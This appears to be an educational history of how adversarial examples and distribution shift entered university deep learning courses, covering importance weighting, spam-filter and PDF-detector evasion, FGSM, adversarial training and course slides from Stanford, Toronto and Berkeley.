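# How adversarial examples and distribution shift became standard deep learning course content

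## Adversarial examples and distribution shift before deep learning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might add a few innocent words to a message so that a spam filter misses it. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. For example, a filter that worked well two years ago might miss much of today's spam because spam has changed.

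Researchers worked on adversarial examples and distribution shift before deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took over much of machine learning. Both topics have since reached general deep learning courses, as distinct from electives on security, robustness or safety. It is less clear how regularly these courses cover them and what students learn. Both topics bear on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, so their history can help teachers who want to bring other alignment topics into ordinary courses.

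### Why a good test score can mislead

In supervised learning a programmer collects examples, each a pair of an input x (an image, say) and a label y ("cat"), and fits a function f that maps inputs to labels. A loss function scores every prediction, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Training searches for the f with the lowest average loss on the n examples in hand:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

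Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, but the programmer cares about the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population p(x, y) of inputs and labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, presents training as minimising the empirical risk in the hope of also lowering the risk, since nobody can collect the whole population.

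The expectation that a trained model will work on new data rests on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, under which training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Distribution shift*, lecture notes for a University of Pennsylvania course, Wong (2022) writes the "identically distributed" part as p_train = p_test. The usual safeguard against overestimating a model's accuracy is a held-out test set that the model never trains on, but this depends on the assumption just as much as training does. An error rate of 8.5% on 10,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, but that precise estimate applies only to the population those images came from.

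The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution can fail even when no one is trying to defeat the system. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey imagines a company that develops pattern recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for use on other makers' cameras, which produce different images.

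An adversary breaks the assumption in another way, by changing inputs based on the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write A(x) for whatever the adversary makes out of an input x, so the classifier receives A(x) instead of x. They point out that learning methods for drifting data do not solve this problem, because those methods let the data source change over time but not in response to the classifier.

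Some cases fall between deliberate attacks and ordinary distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this pattern, applicants change their shoes without becoming more creditworthy. The use of the model has changed the data, although the applicants aren't attacking it the way a spammer attacks a filter.

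### Three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the probability of each input, p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, p(y) is the probability of each label overall, and p(x|y) is the probability of each input given the label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these changes and which stays fixed.

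Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input features (which statisticians call covariates) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk that goes with it.

Under label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. For example, a disease may become more common from one winter to the next while its symptoms stay the same, so a model that infers the disease from the symptoms will use the wrong base rate.

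Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct label. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with a map of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region.

The textbook also offers a rule of thumb, which is to assume covariate shift where x causes y, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift where y causes x, as a disease causes its symptoms. The two categories can overlap. Wong lists a move from 50% dogs and 50% cats to 90% dogs and 10% cats under covariate shift. This changes the label frequencies, as in label shift, but if every photograph clearly shows a dog or a cat, p(y|x) stays the same and both descriptions hold. His example of label shift, in which experts find that they have been calling a certain dog a cat, is harder to defend, because a change in the labelling rule is concept shift under the definitions above.

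Such restrictions are necessary because no method can cope with every shift, so any guarantee has to start from an assumption about what stays fixed. Suppose that the images of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so that people now call cats dogs and dogs cats. A classifier with accuracy a before the flip has accuracy 1 − a after it, so 95% becomes 5%, and no classifier can beat 50% both before and after. Unlabelled images collected after the flip don't help, because they look the same as the earlier ones.

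### Importance weighting

Covariate shift is an assumption strong enough to work with. Let q(x) be the distribution of inputs in training and p(x) the distribution in use, with the same p(y|x) in both. The risk in use is

Σ p(x) p(y|x) loss(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

Σ q(x) p(y|x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × loss(f(x), y)

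This second expression is an average over the training distribution, in which each example counts with the weight β(x) = p(x)/q(x). Inputs that are more common in use than in training get a weight above 1, and the rest get less. So one can estimate the loss in a setting from which one has no labels, or train for that setting, by reweighting the examples one already has. (A similar identity handles label shift, with weights p(y)/q(y).)

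In a hypothetical set of street images available for training a classifier, 90% were taken by day and 10% by night, but the two will be equally common in use. Day images in use look like day images in training, and likewise for night, so only the mix differs. The classifier errs on 5% of day images and 40% of night images.

| | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in training data | 90% | 10% | 100% |
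| Share in use | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Error rate | 5% | 40% | |
| Contribution to measured error | 4.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Contribution to error in use | 2.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Weight (use ÷ training) | 0.56 | 5 | |

A team tests its model on 1,000 held-out images with the training mix, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. The model gets 45 day images and 40 night images wrong, so the team reports an error of 8.5%. With the weights, the day mistakes count for 45 × 0.56 ≈ 25 and the night mistakes for 40 × 5 = 200. The total is 225 in 1,000, or 22.5%, which is the error in use. The team can calculate this from the new mix of day and night, without any labels from the new setting.

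In practice the ratio p(x)/q(x) is unknown, and for whole images it can't be estimated by counting. Dive into Deep Learning describes a method that pools equal numbers of training inputs and unlabelled inputs from use, then trains a second classifier to tell which group each came from. The odds that the classifier assigns to "use" are an estimate of the weight. In the street example, the correct odds equal the weights in the table. A day image in the pool comes from use with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, which gives odds of 0.56. For a night image the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, which gives odds of 5.

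Large weights make the estimate noisier. The 22.5% depends mostly on 100 night images, whose error rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If night images had made up 1% of the data, their weight would have been 50, and ten images would have represented half of all use. The standard error of their error rate would then be about 15 points, making the total uncertain by nearly 8 points. The textbook suggests capping the weights at some constant, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

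With no night images in training, the method fails because the weight becomes 0.5 divided by zero. The day images still show that day contributes 2.5 points to the error in use, but the night error could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. Reweighting the day images cannot narrow that range. Inputs that the training distribution never or rarely produces are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

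Dive into Deep Learning describes a case from its authors' experience. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy older men, so it collected blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormones, diet or many other differences unrelated to the disease. The data lacked the healthy older men whom the test would need to distinguish from patients, and the authors thought conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem.

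### From survey statistics to a book on dataset shift

Statisticians knew a version of this problem from sample surveys, where the people who answer differ from the population. One of Storkey's examples is a street survey, which misses people who have trouble walking. He traces the first solution to such selection bias to a 1974 paper by James Heckman. He credits the later term "covariate shift" to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whose paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) also showed when weighting helps in fitting a model. With a large sample, the best weight is the density ratio p(x)/q(x) if the model is too simple to express the truth, but unweighted fitting is best if the model has the correct form. For samples of moderate size, the best choice lies between these two, and Shimodaira gave a criterion for finding it.

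Whether the weights are needed depends on the form of the model. A straight line cannot fit the whole of a curve, so the weights make it fit more closely in the region where the inputs will lie when the model is used. A model flexible enough to follow the whole curve does not need the weights.

Storkey took that last point further, arguing that covariate shift has no fundamental consequence for modelling. If p(y|x) is the same everywhere, then a good model of it is good everywhere, and reweighting is a way to save computation by fitting a simple model locally. He accepted that this can be worthwhile. His argument seems right about fitting a model, but it doesn't address measuring a model's error. The identity behind importance weighting holds for any f, good or bad, so the team with the street images would need the weights to learn its model's true error rate even if it didn't plan to retrain.

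The collection in which Storkey made this argument grew out of a workshop at the 2006 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a major machine learning conference. Most of its chapters on algorithms are about estimating and using importance weights. One of these chapters, by Amir Globerson and three co-authors, treats an adversary as a source of covariate shift. They imagine an opponent who deletes the input features whose absence would hurt the classifier most at test time, and they train a classifier to perform as well as possible under the worst such deletion. It outperformed a standard support vector machine (SVM), then a widely used classifier, on handwritten digits and spam when features were missing.

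### Spammers and spam filters

Most early work on adversaries began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, identifies a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues as the first seminal work. By then, spammers had learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and to insert words typical of legitimate mail. When engineers patched the filters, spammers found new ways around them.

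Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each weigh gains against losses. Their filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message whose total score exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores looks for the least damaging set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If a message is 3 points above the threshold and each added harmless word lowers the total by 1.2, the spammer needs to add three. The spammer makes the changes only if the loss is smaller than the value of getting the message delivered, since an email that no longer sells anything is useless. The filter's designer can predict these changes and build a filter that accounts for them. In the paper's spam experiments, that filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

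The analysis assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and asked what a spammer could learn by sending test messages and watching which ones get through. They found that the spammer could learn a lot, at least about linear classifiers, which (like naive Bayes) add up a weighted score. The spammer starts with a blocked message and changes it, one feature at a time, into one that passes. The feature whose change flips the verdict must carry weight, and further queries measure the other weights against it.

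Lowd and Meek proved that when features take continuous values, an attacker can use a manageable number of queries to get as close as he likes to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter. When features are simply present or absent, as words are, finding out which ones matter can be computationally intractable. If all changes count equally, the attacker can still beat the filter without understanding it, using at most twice the minimum number of changes.

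### Gradient attacks

Linear classifiers were easy to attack, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would hold up better. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear SVM. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this low rate to the SVM's nonlinearity. However, the attack was a kind suited to linear classifiers.

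Both men then joined a team that tried something stronger. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, to give the date of the open copy of a paper from 2013, start from the score g(x) that a classifier computes before it decides, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". The attacker looks for the input with the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original:

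minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Later researchers call such a limit the perturbation budget. To solve the problem, the attacker computes the gradient of g, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature of the input, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step ends outside the permitted distance, he moves the point back to the edge. He then repeats the process. The method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including SVMs and neural networks. For a neural network, he computes the gradient with the chain rule, as in training, but with respect to the input instead of the weights.

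Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack on images of handwritten digits, using a linear SVM that distinguished 3s from 7s. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white. The SVM reliably classified the altered 3s as 7s, although they only weakly resembled a 7.

Their main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detector counted keywords in the structure of each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got past the linear SVM almost every time. An attacker who did not have the detector succeeded only slightly less often by training a substitute on 100 files, labeled by querying the real detector, and attacking the substitute instead.

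The neural networks, which were small and had a single hidden layer, seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues explained that a network's score can be almost flat far from its decision boundary, so the gradient is close to zero and the attack stops before making progress. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards regions full of legitimate files, the attack had a direction to follow again, and many more files evaded the networks. The apparent robustness had come largely from a weakness in the attack. Biggio and Roli conclude more generally that surviving an attack designed for another system is no evidence of security.

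At about the same time, another group found the same weakness in deep networks while trying to visualise what the networks had learned, and this finding drew far more attention. Biggio and Roli object to accounts that date the field from it. They have a personal interest in the question, but the dates of the earlier papers support their objection.

### Did courses cover either topic?

There is little evidence of what was taught in these years. In the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that textbook techniques assume identical training and test distributions. Storkey writes that textbook methods presume either that the two match or that a mismatch makes no difference. These statements are useful evidence of what a student in 2009 would have found in a standard text, but they come from people introducing a book on the missing subject, who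 had a reason to emphasize the gap. They also describe methods rather than syllabi, and a lecturer could well have warned a class about changing data even if the textbook didn't mention it.

Dalvi and colleagues complained in 2004 that researchers had paid little attention to the presence of an adversary, and according to the jacket of the 2009 volume, the same was true of dataset shift "until recently". Discussion of these topics took place mainly in specialised venues. For adversaries, Biggio and Roli list a 2007 NIPS workshop on computer security, a special issue of a journal, and an annual workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Few general machine learning courses are likely to have been ahead of the research community here. Most probably stated the i.i.d. assumption and moved on, though without syllabi from the period this is an inference.

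## 2013 to 2016: adversarial examples reach the first deep learning lectures

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made adversarial examples widely known, but it began as a study of what neural networks learn. Szegedy and colleagues first studied hidden units, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Earlier researchers had tried to learn what a unit detects by collecting the images that give it the highest values. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units pick out equally coherent sets of images, so single units have no special status. They then changed images instead of selecting them, and called the results "adversarial examples".

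Szegedy and colleagues published their paper late in 2013, a few months after the one by Biggio and colleagues. Goodfellow (2018), a co-author of the Szegedy paper, calls the two discoveries concurrent in notes to a later lecture. His first written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012.

### The smallest change that flips a label

Biggio and colleagues had fixed a distance and looked for the lowest score within it. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a target label l, they wanted the change r that solves

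minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of r, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in general, so they minimised a substitute:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the classifier towards label l. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to search for a value of c that gives a small change and still produces label l.

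They tried this on several small classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; on AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes; and on a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters. For every image on every network, they found an altered version that the network got wrong but people could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet classified every photograph in one altered set as "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary digital image.

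Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits, people could hardly read them, but a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to 0%.

Their results also gave an early reason to doubt that depth was the cause. A plain linear classifier needed an average change of 0.062, about the same as the 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers. A linear classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights needed 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits.

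### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues expected each network to have its own weak points, since training starts from random weights. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained one network on the first half, and made adversarial examples against it. They then gave those examples to two other networks, one trained on the same images but with different layer sizes, and one with the same layer sizes but trained on the other half of the images.

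| Error rate of the second network | Different layer sizes, same images | Same layer sizes, different images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial changes of average size 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes transferred poorly to the network with different training data, as expected from a search for changes that only just fool the first network. The enlarged changes caused errors on 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore cause many errors in a network he has never had access to, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with their substitute PDF detector.

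Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that these examples might be so improbable that a test set never includes one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby, as every real number has a rational number nearby.

They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the bounds for all eight layers gives about 790,000. They pointed out that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

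### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Many people had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier and its weighted score, w·x. An attacker adds a change η, and no entry of η may be larger than ε. The score moves by w·η. To raise it as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε:

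η = ε sign(w)

With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

For example, an image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that they lie between 0 and 1, that the average absolute weight is 0.01, and that ε is 8/255, or 8 grey levels. The aligned change raises the score by

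3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The effect on the score is zero on average, with a standard deviation (assuming weights of equal size) of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Both changes alter every pixel value by the same amount, but the aligned change has about 55 times the effect. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression, which converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the original score is −0.5. The aligned change raises the probability from 38% to 61%, while a typical random change moves it by less than half a percentage point.

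The gap widens with the size of the image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

| Effect on the score (ε = 8/255, weights of size 0.01) | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned change | 0.96 | 47 |
| Random signs (standard deviation) | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| Ratio | 55 | 388 |

The last column is correct only if weights stay the same size as images grow, which may not be true. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the aligned effect grows only with √n and the random effect does not grow at all. Their ratio is √n either way, so random noise remains a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

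### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to deep networks. Engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. The most common, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the network's loss J is nearly linear close to an image x, then

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

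where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient now plays the part of the weights w, so the most damaging change is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one pass forwards through the network to compute the loss and one pass backwards to compute the gradient, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimiser for each image.

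The paper's best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 58% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

The method also worked on whole test sets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear (softmax) classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a type of deep network, to 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the method with ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%.

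The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation, and so does the way mistakes transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for the maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to points it has stored. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The deep network apparently resembled a linear classifier, although Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

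### Adversarial training as a regulariser

A fast attack also made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with their slow method, mixing a changing pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network. They got the test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% for dropout (switching off random units during training), but only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

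With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could build the attack into the loss itself:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, so clean and adversarial images counted equally. The adversarial images are new at every step because the gradient depends on the network's current parameters.

For logistic regression, one can write out the effect exactly. With labels y of +1 or −1, ordinary training minimises the average of

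log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The worst permitted change lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This looks like L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But the adversarial penalty is inside the logarithm, so it fades once the margin is large, while weight decay applies whatever the margin. On the maxout network, an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%, but adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

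Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training mainly as a regulariser, a technique for improving accuracy on new data. On ordinary MNIST test images, it reduced the maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference is ten images, about the size of the standard error on either figure. A larger version of the network gives stronger evidence. Its error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it, although a better rule for when to stop training also contributed to the lower error.

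The effect on adversarial images was much larger, with the error rate on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size made little difference, as the linear argument predicts, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. But the 17.9% applies only to the one-step attack used in training, and the network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%.

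### Stanford's first deep learning class

The linear explanation reached a university lecture within two months. In January 2015, Stanford began teaching CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*. Stanford (2015) advertised it as a new class introducing students to deep learning through computer vision. Karpathy, who designed the course and was its main instructor, calls it the university's first deep learning class. He says enrolment grew from 150 in 2015 to 330 in 2016 and 750 in 2017.

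About 15 of the 66 pages of slides for Stanford's 2 February 2015 lecture cover adversarial examples (Li and Karpathy, 2015). The official syllabus does not mention them and gives only the lecture's title, "Understanding and visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks". Anyone relying on the syllabus would date the topic's arrival a year too late. Other courses may also have taught it without listing it.

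The slides introduce the topic through visualisation. They first explain how to find an image that maximises the score of some class, then raise the question of whether the same optimisation could "fool" a network. They then show the images that Szegedy and colleagues altered so that a network labelled them as ostriches, along with meaningless patterns that networks label with over 99% confidence. An older example, from 2011, shows different images that are given the same description by HOG, a hand-designed method of describing images.

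Li and Karpathy then work through an attack on a logistic regression with ten inputs:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Change | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The original score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of about 5%. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, bringing it to 2 and raising the probability to 88%. A change of 0.5 is noticeable for inputs of this size, but according to the slides, a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 inputs, so each one needs a much smaller change.

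Li and Karpathy concluded that the problem came from the mathematical form of the models and the training objective, and predicted that deep learning would solve it. The linear example supports the view that depth isn't the cause. The prediction had less support, since the best evidence for it at the time was a partial defence on MNIST. Jonathon Shlens, a co-author of the FGSM paper, gave an invited talk to the class on 2 March, but the syllabus does not list its subject.

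At the end of that month, Karpathy (2015) took the argument to a wider audience in a blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. He trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a class score with respect to the image is that class's weights, so he could produce a fooling image without backpropagation by adding a fraction of those weights to a photograph.

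His classifier's top prediction was correct only about 3% of the time, so it is unsurprising that he could fool it. The demonstration shows that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples on realistic images, but not that it explains the failures of much more accurate deep networks.

### From a saliency map to an attack

By the following year, the topic had its own line in Stanford's syllabus, which listed "Adversarial fooling examples" for 3 February 2016, directly after visualisations, DeepDream and artistic style transfer. The grouping makes technical sense because all of them backpropagate through the network to the input image.

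Ordinary training adjusts the weights and leaves the image unchanged. Li, Karpathy and Johnson (2016) explain how to do the reverse in their lecture slides, *Understanding and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks*. They feed an image into the network, choose a unit, set the gradient at that unit's layer to 1 for the unit and 0 for all the others, and backpropagate to the image. The resulting gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit.

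A saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that matter most to a classification, takes two lines. In this sketch, `gradient(a, x)` stands for a backward pass that computes the gradient of `a` with respect to the pixels of `x`:

```
g = gradient(scores(x)[correct], x)
saliency = largest absolute value of g across the colour channels
```

The programmer displays the map and leaves the image as it was. To make a fooling image, he replaces the correct class with a wrong one, adds the gradient to the image, and repeats:

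```
while label(x) != target:
    g = gradient(scores(x)[target], x)
    x = x + step * g
```

FGSM needs no loop. It uses the gradient of the loss on the correct label, and takes one step of fixed size:

```
g = gradient(loss(scores(x), correct), x)
x = x + epsilon * sign(g)
```

A complete program would also keep the pixel values in their valid range. A saliency map uses only the size of the gradient, while FGSM uses only its sign. A student who has written the first program has already done the difficult part of the other two.

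*Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a set of notes on the 2016 lecture, shows that the lecture's other topics fit the same pattern.

| Technique | Starting image | Gradient of | Use of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Photograph | Score of the correct class | Display its absolute value |
| Class visualisation | Blank image | Score of a chosen class | Add it repeatedly |
| DeepDream | Photograph | Half the sum of a layer's squared activations | Add it repeatedly |
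| Style transfer | Any image | Mismatch with the content of one picture and the style of another | Follow it downhill repeatedly |
| Fooling image | Photograph | Score of a wrong class | Add it until the label changes |

In DeepDream, the programmer sets the gradient at a layer equal to the layer's activations, which strengthens whatever the layer has detected. ImageNet contains many images of dogs, so a network trained on it tends to turn clouds into dogs.

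According to the same notes, Karpathy repeated the logistic regression example, then mixed a little of the goldfish weights into a photograph until a linear classifier was certain that it showed a goldfish. He said that one can train on adversarial examples, but it is always possible to find new ones. Changing the type of classifier helps somewhat, but the new classifier works less well on ordinary images. He ended by listing the uses of backpropagating to the image: understanding, segmenting, inverting, fun and confusion.

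Students also had to write an attack. Narayanan (2017), who archived the 2016 course, lists "Saliency maps and Fooling Images" as a part of the third assignment. For the fooling images, students completed a function that takes a photograph and a target class and performs gradient ascent until the network outputs that class. The rest of the assignment covered image captioning and image generation, so students did not have to defend a network or measure its accuracy under attack.

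The exercise had a predecessor in the course's first year. In the notebook *Visualizing and Breaking ConvNets*, which refers back to the lecture of 2 February 2015, students modify a five-layer network to return the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, then use this gradient to draw saliency maps.

Other universities could adopt the topic by reusing Stanford's material. A University of Massachusetts course, *COMPSCI 697L Deep Learning*, whose calendar matches autumn 2016, links to the CS231n notes and lists "Adversarial fooling examples" in the same words, again next to style transfer. The listing is weak evidence of independent interest in the topic, since the teachers may have adopted it with the rest of Stanford's course. They scheduled "Societal implications of AI" for a separate session two weeks later, which suggests that they did not see adversarial examples mainly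 as a question of harm.

### A Toronto seminar and a textbook

In 2015, a student in a University of Toronto graduate seminar gave a 15-minute talk based on the FGSM paper. Patterson, in *Adversarial Examples*, opens with the contrast that also underlies the Stanford lectures. One slide gives the usual rule for training, which changes the weights, and the next replaces the weights with pixels:

w ← w − η∇_w J

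x ← x ± η∇ₓJ

In these rules, η is the step size. Patterson used a picture of Sanja Fidler, a computer vision researcher at Toronto, and the label "fiddler crab" for a demonstration.

Patterson gave more attention to adversarial training than to attacks, and he skipped the mathematical properties of adversarial examples with the remark "Ain't nobody got time for that". He built up the mixed loss term by term, then passed on the paper's advice to use a larger network and to use the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. He reported the improvements from 0.94% to 0.84% and from 89.4% to 17.9%.

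The slides also misstate the step size as 0.07 and describe it as just below 1/2⁷, which they round to 0.08. The paper used 0.007, and 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a step of 0.07 changes each pixel by about nine grey levels instead of one, so a student who copied it would have found the attack stronger and easier to see than the paper suggests.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville treated the topic similarly in *Deep Learning* (2016), the first major textbook on the subject, placing adversarial training in section 7.13 of the chapter on regularisation. They mention computer security but leave it "beyond the scope of this chapter", and focus instead on how adversarial training can reduce error on the original i.i.d. test set. They add that a purely linear model cannot learn to resist adversarial examples, whereas a neural network can be nearly constant around each training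 point and still follow the larger trends in the data.

This made adversarial examples relevant to anyone who wanted a more accurate model, even if they didn't expect an attacker. The evidence for that benefit was still limited, because Goodfellow and colleagues had reported only small gains in ordinary accuracy in 2014, on MNIST.

### Goodfellow's lecture at Berkeley

Goodfellow himself gave students a much fuller account on 5 October 2016, in a guest lecture to CS 294-131, a graduate deep learning course at the University of California, Berkeley. By then he was a researcher at OpenAI. His slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), cover causes, attacks and defences.

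He began the history with Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 work on spam filters, then covered the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues before turning to Szegedy. He also told the class that the problem affects decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as neural networks. He illustrated the linear case with pictures from Karpathy's blog post, so material was by then moving in both directions between research papers and courses.

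Much of the lecture was about attacks on systems whose inner workings the attacker does not know. The attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and relies on it also working on the target, as Biggio and colleagues had done with the PDF detector. Researchers had attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind this way. Others had shown that adversarial images can still work when photographed. Goodfellow also raised hypothetical attacks on self-driving cars, such as an object that a car's vision system would classify as open road.

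He was discouraging about defences. One slide lists about a dozen that failed, including weight decay, dropout, added noise, ensembles of networks, and attempts to remove the perturbation before classification. Adversarial training worked best in experiments, but it still had weaknesses.

He also described virtual adversarial training, a variant that works without labels. The model first predicts what an image shows, for example "probably a bird, maybe a plane". An attack then searches for a small change to the image that would alter this prediction, and training pushes the model to make the same prediction before and after the change. Adversarial examples can therefore help a model learn from unlabelled data, even when nobody is attacking it.

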